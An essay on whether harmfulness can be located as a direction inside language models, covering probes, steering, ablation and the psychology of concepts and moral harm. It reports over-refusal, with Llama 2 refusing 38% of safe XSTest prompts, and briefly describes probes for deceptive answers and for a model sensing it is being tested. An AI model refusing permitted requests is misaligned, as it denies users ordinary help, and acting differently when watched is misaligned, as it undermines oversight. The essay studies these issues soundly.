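# Are Concepts Like Harmfulness Coherent Enough to Locate Inside a Language Model?

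## What it means to locate a concept inside a language model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers in the field often try to find where a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, represents a human concept, and then measure or adjust the concept there. Harmfulness is an obvious target because developers want their models to refuse harmful requests and help with the rest, and a model's reply doesn't reliably show whether the model classified the request as harmful.

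OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* opens with a borderline case in which a user asks ChatGPT for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a Fourth of July show, doing a school project or making explosives, and could use the same words in each case. Given a detailed version of the question, OpenAI's o3 model answered in full, while GPT-5 withheld the specifics and pointed to manuals and licensed professionals. These replies don't establish whether either model registered the request as harmful, partly because a refusal can come from one alarming word. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt, flatly refused 38% of them, and it treated a question about buying a can of coke as a request for something illegal.

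So a researcher would like to read the model's internal state instead of its reply. Companies already do this. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers that take the internal state of Google's Gemini models as input and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. These classifiers add very little computation, since the model has already computed their input.

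### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design most current language models use, each layer computes an update from the list and adds that update to the list. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, and its contents for one token at one layer an activation. An activation of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, where n is usually in the thousands.

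A researcher has to choose which layer and which tokens to look at. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, read harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction. Kramár and colleagues test several probes, the simplest of which averages over every token of the prompt at a layer near the middle of the network.

A direction is an arrow in the space of activations, and is also a list of n numbers. The simplest method for finding one, called the difference in means, is to average the activations for a set of harmful requests and for a set of harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other.

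v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Dividing v by its length |v| gives a direction u of length 1. The position of a new activation x along u is their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries.

score(x) = u · x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + uₙxₙ

A linear probe also takes a weighted sum, but here an optimiser picks the weights.

p(x) = σ(w · x + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p comes out near 1 on the harmful examples and near 0 on the harmless ones. Whoever runs the probe then sets a threshold and flags everything above it. The weights w form a direction too, so it makes sense to compare them with v. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths:

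cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

It is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites.

Researchers can also change the activation while the model runs. Steering adds α times the direction to the activation, where α sets the strength and sign of the change. Ablation subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the direction.

steering: x′ = x + αu

ablation: x′ = x − (u · x)u

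In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) apply both methods to harmfulness, but rescale the activation to its original length after steering.

### Eight prompts in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations consisted of only two numbers. The prompts below imitate the pairs in XSTest, where Röttger and colleagues made minimal edits to turn a safe request into an unsafe one. The activations are made up.

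| Harmless prompt | Activation | Score | Harmful counterpart | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a Python process | (0, 1) | 0.8 | Kill a person | (3, 5) | 5.8 |
| Kill weeds in a garden | (1, 0) | 0.6 | Kill a neighbour's dog | (4, 4) | 5.6 |
| Steal a car in a video game | (2, 1) | 2.0 | Steal a car from the street | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| Build a weapon in Minecraft | (1, 2) | 2.2 | Build a weapon in a garage | (4, 6) | 7.2 |

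The harmless mean is (1, 1) and the harmful mean is (4, 5), so v = (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). "Kill a person" scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8, and the other scores are computed the same way. The point halfway between the two means, (2.5, 3), scores 3.9, which is a natural threshold. All eight prompts fall on the correct side of it.

The firework question has activation (3, 2) and scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, which is just inside the harmless range. Steering with α = 3 moves the activation to (4.8, 4.4) and raises its score to 6.4, the harmful average. Ablation moves it to (0.96, −0.72), with a score of 0. Ordinary harmless prompts average 1.4, so zero isn't neutral in this model, and the ablated activation lies outside anything the eight examples cover.

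The eight prompts don't determine a unique direction, either. The horizontal direction (1, 0) with a threshold of 2.5 also separates them perfectly, and so does the vertical direction (0, 1) with a threshold of 3. The horizontal direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the original direction and agrees with it on every labelled example. But it gives the firework question, the only case where anyone needed help, a score of 3 and so classifies it as harmful, which the original direction does not.

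### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts lie along straight lines inside a model is a conjecture, known as the linear representation hypothesis. It grew out of work on word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language models assigned to single words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the one for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", which suggested that gender corresponded to a direction in the space. The pattern is less consistent than its fame suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on the original kind of test but under 30% on a larger one. The modern form of the hypothesis, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions,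 became popular after a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase that year and 447 in 2025.

The evidence Lee and colleagues collect supports the hypothesis that models represent features as directions for some concepts but not for others. Several models represent the days of the week as a circle, so the claim that every feature is a direction is false. The weaker claim that some features are directions is hard to refute, because any counterexample can be treated as a feature the claim doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is testable only once a researcher specifies the model, the place inside it, the exact feature and the dataset.

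A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on exactly which feature it is trained to detect. When Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a model that had learned the board game Othello, probes that distinguished black stones from white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes that distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99%. The model represented the board linearly, but by whose stones they were rather than by colour, which is how a person would more naturally describe them. A weak probe for harmfulness might likewise mean that the model has no such concept, or that it divides requests by a similar but different distinction.

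Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three things researchers had meant by "linear". The first is that the differences between matched pairs, such as king and queen or man and woman, all point the same way. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector changes the concept without changing others. Park and colleagues prove that these three meanings are linked under a suitable definition of angle, in which two concepts are perpendicular whenever each can vary independently of the other.

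That proviso about angles matters in practice because training doesn't fix them. If we halve the second number of every activation in the toy model and double the weights that read it, the output stays the same, but the cosine between (3, 4) and (1, 0) rises from 0.6 to 0.83. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, each with a different standard for when two representations are equivalent. There is also a mismatch between theory and experiment, since Park and colleagues' proofs concern the last layer, while Lee and colleagues observe that most experiments find the clearest directions in the middle layers.

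A more basic worry is that harmfulness may not fit Park and colleagues' definition of a concept as something that can change in isolation. Gender in "king" and "queen" comes close, but it is doubtful that anyone can change the harmfulness of a request and nothing else. Swapping a Python process for a person also changes the topic and the likely speaker, and a difference in means includes all of these changes. Park and colleagues note that probes can be affected similarly, since a probe for French could also pick up maleness if French text were disproportionately about men.

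### What "the model has a harmfulness direction" can mean

The sentence can make at least three claims, which need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the label can be decoded, meaning that some weighted sum of the model's activations predicts which requests people marked as harmful. Accuracy on new examples is the right test of this claim, but not of any stronger one.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the direction, meaning that later layers read it and the output depends on it. Suppose the later layers of the toy model read only the first number of each activation. The vertical direction (0, 1) still sorts all eight prompts, but ablating it doesn't change the output. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) describes the usual test, which is to remove the information and see whether the model gets worse at a task it can't do without it. *Mechanistic Interpretability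 Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends the same kind of check for any candidate representation.

A probe can rely on features that have little effect on a model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned parts. Removing features that both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive to flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When they repeated the experiment over five resamplings of the data, the gap between the first two groups shrank to about 10.5% against 5.9%. A model can also use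 information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision models that count objects, swapping some middle-layer activations changed the model's count, although probes recovered little about the count from them.

An intervention can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't use the exact direction being altered. In the toy model, which uses only one number, ablating u = (0.6, 0.8) from the firework question cuts that number from 3 to 0.96, so behaviour may well change. But the model uses the direction (1, 0), which only overlaps with u. Steering has a further problem, because a hard enough push in any direction may disturb a model. To control for this, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview also reports steering with irrelevant vectors, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

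The strongest claim is that the direction represents harmfulness rather than something correlated with it in the data. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. High accuracy is weak evidence for this claim. Maruyama and Pace computed harmfulness directions at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. Near the start, when the network was still close to random, the directions already ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 90% of the time. That figure fell to between 60 and 80% when they had a language model reword the test prompts. A nearly random network has no concept of harm, so much of the early accuracy must have come from vocabulary. By the end of training, accuracy on the reworded prompts was high again, which suggests that the later directions capture more than vocabulary.

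Agreement between independent measures would help show that a concept has been located, but such measures don't always agree. Anthropic built a difference-in-means probe for whether Claude Mythos Preview internally registers a conversation as a test, and found that it correlated only weakly with a second method for detecting the same thing. Zhao and colleagues have more encouraging evidence for harmfulness. They followed a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction switched the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction, which makes a model decline, generally left the answer at "No". This ties the harmfulness direction to the model's answers about harm, which are much closer to the concept's meaning than a probe score is, though they may still differ from the answers people would give.

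### Three senses of "coherent"

Whether a direction in a language model can represent harmfulness depends on whether harmfulness is a coherent concept. "Coherent" can mean that the concept is one thing rather than several, that different people and the datasets they label share it, or that it stays the same across contexts. A concept may have any of these properties without the others.

Harmfulness is less clearly one thing in real data than in the toy example. In the toy example, each harmful prompt sits exactly (3, 4) away from its harmless twin, so ablating u moves both to the same point and no probe could tell them apart. Shah and colleagues trained separate probes for 55 kinds of harm in Llama 3.1 8B, from racial hate to employment scams. Although the 55 directions were nearly parallel at almost every layer, as they would be if harmfulness were one thing, ablating each direction left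 some information about harm behind, because new probes trained on what was left were also highly accurate.

People themselves may not share one concept of harm. If they judge harm by resemblance to a prototype, or typical case, they may agree about murder but disagree about fireworks, and the labels will depend on who supplied them. Datasets also differ. In the toy model, a second team whose harmful and harmless averages happened to differ only in the first number would get (1, 0) and flag the firework question that the first team let through. Shah and colleagues' probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out prompts from their own data and 65% on prompts from other collections, where guessing would give 50%.

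How well a probe or direction tracks a concept can depend on the text around the request. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that even a short exchange can reverse a direction. They fitted an "ethics" direction in Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions with no conversation before them. When they put the questions after a short exchange that declared it opposite day and gave a couple of reversed answers as examples, the direction ranked the unethical answers above the ethical ones. They suggest that the direction may only have tracked which answer was expected. They tried to rule that out for a parallel "factuality" direction by including opposite-day examples in its training data. That direction stayed roughly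 steady on general science questions, but it still reversed on questions about the conversation's topics when they replayed role-play dialogues to the model.

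## How human concepts are structured

The way people sort examples into harmful and harmless partly determines what a harmfulness direction captures. Psychologists have studied such sorting mostly with everyday categories such as birds, furniture and sports. They call a set of things in the world a category and a person's mental representation of that set a concept. They disagree about what form the representation takes.

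### Definitions and prototypes

According to the oldest account, a concept is a definition, a list of conditions that every member of the category meets and nothing else does. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces this view to Plato and Aristotle. The view also shaped early laboratory work. In 1956, Jerome Bruner and colleagues made up categories such as "all red triangles" and measured how quickly participants worked out the rule.

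Everyday categories rarely have such rules. In *Categories and Concepts*, a chapter of Noba's online psychology textbook, Gregory Murphy points out that defining a dog as a four-legged animal that barks wrongly excludes a dog that has lost a leg or its bark. Ludwig Wittgenstein had made the same point about games. Chess, football and solitaire share no single feature that makes them games, but they resemble one another in overlapping ways, as the faces in a family do.

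In 1975 the psychologists Rosch and Mervis found a way to measure family resemblance. They predicted that an item would seem typical if it had features common in its own category and lacked features common in others. To test this without relying on what people already knew, they invented categories with arbitrary features. Participants learned the items with common features sooner and rated them as more typical, and they were slower with items that shared features with another category.

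Prototype theory explains these results by supposing that people store a summary of each category. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) describes three parts of the theory: a set of attributes for the average or ideal member, a measure of how similar a new case is to it, and a threshold above which people say the case belongs to the category. Hampton concedes that some concepts have definitions. A woman is a grandmother if she is the mother of a parent, whether or not she has white hair and bakes cookies. People still find some grandmothers more typical than others, so graded typicality alone doesn't show that a concept lacks a definition.

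### Stored examples and theories

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978 that people may classify a new case without any summary of the category, by comparing the case with the individual examples they remember and choosing the category with the greatest total similarity. Medin and Schaffer tested this with nine figures that varied in four features, such as colour and shape, each with two possible values. With each value coded as 0 or 1, category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, while category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000.

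Participants made fewer errors on 1010 than on 1110, which favours the view that people compare items with stored examples rather than with a prototype. The prototype of A is 1111, so if people relied on it, 1110 should be easier to learn because it matches in three places and 1010 matches in only two. If people relied on stored examples, 1010 should be easier because it is one digit away from two other members of A and from no member of B, whereas 1110 is one digit away from only one other member of A and from two members of B.

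Murphy and Medin argued in 1985 that similarity of either sort leaves out people's reasons for grouping things together. Most people would guess that a party guest who jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed is drunk, although hardly anyone would list jumping into pools clothed as a feature of drunkenness. They guess this because drunkenness would explain the behaviour. On this view, a concept is part of a theory about how things work.

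In experiments that Hampton recounts, Lance Rips looked for cases where people place an object in one category but judge it more similar to another. Participants imagined a round object midway in size between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. Over a set of such pairs, 63% judged that the object belonged to the more variable category, here pizza, but 69% of another group judged it more similar to the less variable one. Hampton replies that an object may have to be more similar to a typical coin to count as a coin than to a typical pizza to count as a pizza. That doesn't explain a second experiment, which described a bird-like creature that hazardous chemicals had made insect-like. Participants rated the result as more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. However, when Hampton described an animal that had zebra parents but looked and behaved like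 a horse because of a special diet, only a third of participants said it was really a zebra.

In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), the philosopher Edouard Machery argues that prototypes, sets of examples and theories have so little in common that psychologists should stop calling them all "concepts". A person may have all three for dogs and use them in different tasks. If Machery is right, it is a mistake to look for the one place where a mind represents dogs, even though all three may be real.

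### How often people change their answers

In *Natural categories* (1978), McCloskey and Glucksberg asked 30 students to judge 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit" in two separate sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends and often changed their answers. *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports that across all the pairs, including the easy ones, 17% of answers went against the majority and 12% changed after a month. For borderline items, up to 22% of answers changed, according to Noba.

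A person might change their answer about whether something belongs to a category for two reasons. Someone who thinks sports require physical effort may be unsure whether hiking takes enough, and apply a stricter threshold one month than the next. Or they may switch criteria from effort to competition, which would include chess and exclude hiking. Verheyen and colleagues had 60 students judge 132 item-category pairs twice, about a month apart, and used a statistical model to group the students by criterion. Between sessions, 73% of the students changed groups for at least one of the six categories. The researchers had picked categories for which earlier participants had split into two groups, so switching may be rarer in other categories.

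Lawrence Barsalou made a more radical claim in 1987, that people build concepts afresh for each situation. Scott (2003), in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability*, summarises the evidence. Barsalou correlated the typicality ratings of every pair of participants in 20 groups, and the group averages ranged from 0.30 to 0.60. When people rated the same items again more than an hour later, their two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.80. Ratings also depended on point of view, with American students judging robins and sparrows highly typical birds from an American perspective and swans and peacocks highly typical from a Chinese one.

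Scott isn't persuaded. Most of the inconsistency in each person's ratings concerned moderately typical items, where ratings can vary most. And students who rate birds from a Chinese point of view may be answering a different question while their concept of a bird stays the same. I find the second reply hard to test, since any effect of context could count as a change of question.

*Typicality* (Dieciuc and Folstein, 2018) reviews evidence on both sides. In one study it describes, ratings of items presented without context correlated at 0.45 between people, and at 0.81 when the same person rated them again two weeks later. When the researchers specified a context, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.88. Much of the disagreement between people may therefore come from each person imagining a different context, and annotators who see a bare prompt may do the same. Dieciuc and Folstein suggest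 that long-term memory holds a fairly stable structure, and that people draw on different parts of it for different tasks.

### How many concepts share one word

Disagreement between people could come from noise around a shared concept or from having different concepts. Marti, Wu and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023). They recruited 1,799 participants, half of whom were asked about animals and half about American politicians. Each participant got one target, such as a finch, and answered 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question came up twice, and participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

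Participants gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. Marti and colleagues report 50% reliability between people, ranging from 33% to 62% across words. They interpret this as two random people being as likely to disagree as to agree, but that can't be quite right. If a share p of people choose one of two options, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. The 33% must therefore measure something other than how often people agree, and the 50% isn't directly comparable with the 88%.

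The better evidence comes from their clustering model, which groups people whose answers could plausibly have come from one shared set of answer probabilities, given how often individuals contradict themselves. The model uses fewer groups unless more would explain the data better. With up to 100 people per word, there were 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. Marti and colleagues then used a method from ecology for estimating how many species a survey has missed, and concluded that at least ten to thirty variants exist in the population even for common nouns. The chance that two random people fell in the same group was roughly 14 to 70% for animals and 13 to 33% for politicians.

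A second experiment gave similar counts with a different method. A thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about 105 features, such as whether a finch is smart, and the model found 6 to 11 groups for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

Participants were mostly unaware of these differences. At most levels of actual agreement, they expected about two thirds of people to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave. An annotator's confidence that a label is obvious is therefore weak evidence that others would choose it.

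These results concern what people associate with a word more than what they apply it to. Celeste Kidd, the senior author, told Scientific American in *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* that people disagree about whether penguins are heavy, presumably because they haven't lifted one. Someone can also think a penguin is more like a whale than an eagle and still pick out the same birds as everyone else, so ten variants of "penguin" need not refer to ten different sets of birds.

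People can also disagree about clear cases. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), 253 participants adjusted cartoon faces to look as happy, sad or ambiguous as possible, and 684 others rated the results. Raters disagreed most about the ambiguous faces when asked whether the emotion was positive or negative. But their ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for the happy faces than for the ambiguous ones, even after the researchers accounted for how each person used the scale.

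### What each account looks like as geometry

If concepts occupied regions of an activation space, the accounts above would predict different shapes. Prototypes give the simplest one. Let m₁ be the average activation of the harmful examples and m₀ the average of the harmless ones, and treat each average as a prototype. A new activation x counts as harmful if it is nearer to m₁:

|x − m₁|² < |x − m₀|²

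Multiplying out both sides gives

|x|² − 2m₁ · x + |m₁|² < |x|² − 2m₀ · x + |m₀|²

The |x|² terms cancel, which leaves nothing that could make the boundary curve. Writing v for m₁ − m₀ and c for the midpoint (m₁ + m₀)/2, we can rearrange the rest as

v · (x − c) > 0

The boundary, where the left-hand side equals zero, is a flat surface through the midpoint and perpendicular to v. Since v is the difference in means, using it with a halfway threshold gives a two-prototype model of a concept. In the toy model of the previous section, the firework question at (3, 2) is √5 ≈ 2.2 from the harmless average and √10 ≈ 3.2 from the harmful one, so it counts as harmless, as it did when we scored it. A linear probe also has a flat boundary, but training can tilt it so that it is no longer perpendicular to v.

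The boundary is flat only if we measure distance the same way for both categories. If harmful requests vary more than harmless ones, as pizzas vary more in size than coins, and we measure distance relative to each category's spread, the boundary curves around the harmless requests.

A score along v also differs from a typicality rating, because typicality peaks at the prototype while the score keeps rising beyond it. In the toy model, the point (7, 9) lies five units from the harmful average but scores 11.4, compared with 6.4 for the average. This kind of score suits properties that come in degrees, like length. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts* distinguishes concepts of these properties from concepts of categories. The score also suits what psychologists call ideals. In an example from Dieciuc and Folstein, the ideal athlete is the fastest and strongest one, not the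 one with average speed and strength. Steering a model far along a harmfulness direction may likewise produce something more extreme than a typical harmful request.

Stored examples can produce boundaries of almost any shape, but accuracy alone may not reveal them. For Medin and Schaffer's nine figures, the difference between the category means is (0.55, 0.10, 0.55, 0.35). Scoring the figures along this direction, with a halfway threshold of 0.78, sorts all nine correctly but gives 1110 a higher score than 1010 (1.20 versus 1.10). A stored-example model in which each mismatched digit cuts similarity to a fifth reverses that order, assigning 1010 to category A with 92% probability and 1110 with 76%. People also made fewer errors on 1010 than on 1110. To tell the two models apart, a researcher has to compare which figures are harder to classify.

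Some categories are disjunctive, meaning that there are separate ways to belong. A baseball pitch is a strike if the batter swings and misses, or lets it pass through the strike zone. Suppose harmless requests sit at (0, 0) and two unrelated kinds of harmful request sit at (4, 0) and (−4, 0). The harmful average is then also (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero, and no straight line separates harmful from harmless. If the two kinds sit at (4, 0) and (0, 4) instead, the direction (1, 1) separates them perfectly from the harmless requests, although the harmful "prototype" at (2, 2) resembles neither kind. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so unrelated kinds of harm could easily fall into the second arrangement. Finding a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests therefore doesn't show that harmfulness is a single concept.

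A concept with a definition would have a sharp boundary and no degrees of membership, since every grandmother is equally a grandmother. A difference in means between grandmothers and other people would still reflect typical features such as white hair. Concepts that depend on theories would look irregular in a space of surface features, because Rips's creature remained a bird while its features changed. They might still lie along a direction in a later layer, once the network had computed the relevant causes.

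If context shifted every activation by the same amount, the direction would still be right and only the threshold would need to change. But changing the threshold cannot reorder robins and swans. To reorder them, context must either move their activations relative to one another or change the direction, and a probe fitted in one context would then rank cases wrongly in the other.

### Fuzzy concepts can still be measured

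A concept with no sharp boundary can have a reliable representation. People who disagree about who counts as tall can still agree about who is taller. Verheyen and colleagues' model of categorisation has the same structure. The probability that a person answers "yes" when asked whether an item belongs to a category is an S-shaped function of β − θ, where β is the item's position on a criterion and θ is the person's threshold. A linear probe also has this form, with a weighted sum of activations in place of β and a constant in place of −θ. If people differ only in their thresholds, one direction can represent the concept for all of them, and the share who say "yes" rises smoothly along it.

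Averages are also much more stable than individuals. If the ratings of two people correlate at r, the averages of two groups of k people should correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If individual people's ratings correlate at 0.45, the average ratings of two groups of 30 should correlate at 0.96. Scott explains that Rosch's early studies reported such high agreement partly because they compared group averages. A direction fitted to averaged labels could be just as reproducible.

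Averaging labels works less well when people use different criteria. Suppose half of a group counts only competitive games as sports and the other half counts only activities that take physical effort. Chess and hiking each get 50% of the vote, and so does an activity that everyone is unsure about. A direction fitted to those averages would put all three in the same place, which matches nobody's concept of a sport. More labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of that position more precise. Recording who gave each label, and asking each person twice, would show whether the group was unsure or split.

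## What people count as harm

People who label requests as harmful or harmless may share one scale of harm but draw the line at different points, or they may mean different things by "harm". A long-running dispute in psychology bears on which is more likely. Some psychologists think all moral concerns are ultimately about harm, while others think harm is one concern among several.

### One template for harm

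Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that harm is a single concept. According to their theory of dyadic morality, set out at length in 2018, people compare an act with a mental template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable patient (someone who can suffer). The better the act fits, the more harmful and immoral it seems. A chief executive who hits a two-year-old across the face fits very well. A toddler who squashes an ant hardly fits, since toddlers plan little and ants seem to feel little. The template works like a prototype and has no sharp boundary. People can apply it without knowing what happened. When they read that a man intentionally "gished" a little girl and that she cried, they judge that he did something wrong, although "gish" isn't a word.

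Unlike harm in everyday speech, harm in this sense excludes accidents and natural disasters, but it includes any case where the person judging believes there is an agent, a victim and damage, even if there isn't. Schein and Gray borrow an example from the anthropologist Richard Shweder, who reported that Brahmans in India consider it highly immoral for an eldest son to eat chicken after his father's funeral. They believe the son has to purify his father's "death pollution" by eating vegetarian food, and that eating chicken condemns the father's soul to suffering. On Schein and Gray's account, an outsider who sees no victim has the same concept of harm as the Brahmans but different beliefs about who gets hurt. Two annotators could likewise share a concept and still label a request differently because they expect different consequences.

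For years the best-known evidence against a view like this came from studies of "harmless wrongs". In 2000 Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told participants about a brother and sister who have loving, consensual sex in secret, and assured them that no harm resulted. Participants still condemned the act but struggled to say why, which Haidt's team called moral dumbfounding. Many psychologists concluded that people condemn an act first and claim it is harmful afterwards.

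Schein and Gray reply that the participants never believed the assurance. In an earlier study of adults in Philadelphia and rural Brazil, 59% named someone who was damaged by consensual incest, and 64% thought it deserved punishment. When Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the dumbfounding experiment in 2015, participants didn't believe that the sex would have no bad consequences, even after the interviewers argued with them. Gray's group also asked people to rate how harmful and how immoral various acts were, such as murder, taking the bus and rubbing faeces on a Bible. Half the participants had to answer quickly. If people made up the harm afterwards to justify themselves, those who had to hurry should have rated the acts as less harmful, but they rated them as more harmful.

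This is good evidence that people perceive harm quickly and sincerely. It is weaker evidence that perceived harm makes them condemn an act, because Schein and Gray think that finding an act wrong also leads people to see victims. Either direction of influence would produce a strong correlation between harm and wrongness. So an annotator who disapproves of a request, say for erotic fiction, may sincerely label it harmful because of that disapproval.

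A different objection is that people can disagree about right and wrong while agreeing about who suffers. In *Morals and harm* (2016), a letter to the British magazine The Psychologist, Roger Paxton disputed the claim that debates about abortion depend on whether a fetus can feel pain. He argued that they are mostly about principles, such as the rights of the woman and of the fetus, and the point at which a fetus becomes a person. He also doubted that a theory centred on harm to individuals would hold in cultures that give ultimate moral worth to gods or nations.

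Schein and Gray answer that opponents of abortion see a vulnerable child where its defenders see a mass of cells, and that people can also perceive harm to a soul or a nation. This deals with the second complaint better than the first, since two people could agree about everything a fetus feels and still disagree about the woman's rights. If damage to souls, nations and even purity counts as harm, few wrongs could refute the theory, though it can still fail if people's own ratings of harm don't predict their condemnation. So far they have predicted it fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70 across scenarios such as selling one's soul or rolling in urine. But Schein and Gray acknowledged that their account of abstract values was untested, including whether conservatives see harm in disloyalty.

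### Harm as one concern among several

Moral foundations theory, which Haidt and others developed, currently has six foundations. UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain* lists them as care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity, each with an opposite such as harm, cheating or betrayal. Care and fairness are "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" ones, which hold groups together. In surveys, American liberals put more weight on the individualizing foundations, while conservatives put more on the binding ones than liberals do. Each foundation is supposed to have its own evolutionary origin. Care, for example, would have helped our ancestors look after children who stayed vulnerable for years.

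If this theory is right, a request can be objectionable without being harmful. A joke that mocks a religious ritual might violate sanctity but hurt nobody. A dataset that labels both this joke and instructions for poisoning someone "harmful" would then combine two concerns under one name. On Schein and Gray's theory, the annotators would be reporting different degrees of harm.

Some of the best experimental evidence for separate foundations concerns intent. In 2011 Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe found that people largely forgive someone who poisons a cousin without knowing about the cousin's peanut allergy, but are less forgiving of someone who unknowingly sleeps with a long-lost sibling. *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains* (Sweetman and Newman, 2020) repeated one of the experiments with 400 participants instead of 80. Each participant read a story about either poisoning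 or incest, either deliberate or accidental, and rated how wrong the act was from 1 to 7. Innocent intent lowered the ratings for both acts, but about 1.8 times as much for the poisoning, judging by the ratio of the test statistics.

Schein and Gray had already offered an explanation for this pattern. Intention is part of their definition of harm, so it should matter more for more harmful acts, and people consider killing worse than incest. That may explain why intent made a bigger difference to the poisoning, but it doesn't explain why Young and Saxe's participants judged accidental incest to be worse than accidental poisoning, since a milder wrong should be judged milder whether or not it was intended. Sweetman and Newman suggest that readers may pay less attention to what the characters knew in stories about incest because the stories are so strange. They also had only one story of each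 kind. A larger study with 24 stories about physical harm and 24 about purity found the same difference, though nobody had closely replicated that study when Sweetman and Newman wrote. The difference looks real, but it could exist without a separate moral system for purity.

### Moral judgement in the brain

Brain imaging offers some evidence on whether harm and the other moral foundations are one thing. For *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023) scanned 64 people while they rated short descriptions of bad behaviour. Some descriptions violated a moral foundation, and others only broke a convention, like drinking coffee with a spoon. Moral violations of every kind activated a common set of regions more than breaches of convention did. These included the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal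 junction, which people also use to think about what others believe and intend. That fits a theory in which every moral judgement involves the minds of an agent and a victim.

However, a machine-learning program could use the finer pattern of activity to identify which foundation a person was judging. Frederic Hopp, the first author, compares this with a brain region that responds to both houses and faces, but in a different pattern for each. He concludes that the classes of moral behaviour "are not unified", although he thinks the two theories need not exclude each other. *The Moral Foundations MRI Collection*, by Hopp, Youk and colleagues, pools four such studies, with 152 participants in all, so that other researchers can look for the patterns in more than one sample.

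The program does much the same job as a probe on a language model, and its success is open to the same doubt. Descriptions of betrayal and degradation differ in their characters, their settings and the feelings they arouse, and any of these differences could produce a distinct pattern. Even if people judged everything with one template of harm, their brains would still represent what each story was about, and a good decoder could pick that up. Decodable patterns therefore show that the brain distinguishes the foundations, but not that it judges them by separate processes.

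The foundations look less distinct when people watch events unfold instead of reading about one kind of violation at a time. In *Four-dimensional neural space for moral inference*, Chen, Santavirta and colleagues scanned 96 people watching a feature film set in the Finnish Civil War. Another 43 people rated eight-second clips of the film, between them covering 20 qualities, including the good and bad side of each of the six foundations. The researchers sorted the qualities by whether their ratings rose and fell at the same moments, and found four groups, which they named virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion. Harm belonged to vice, along with cheating, betrayal, oppression and degradation, while care belonged to virtue. So the ratings mostly separated good from bad, though authority and its subversion formed their own groups.

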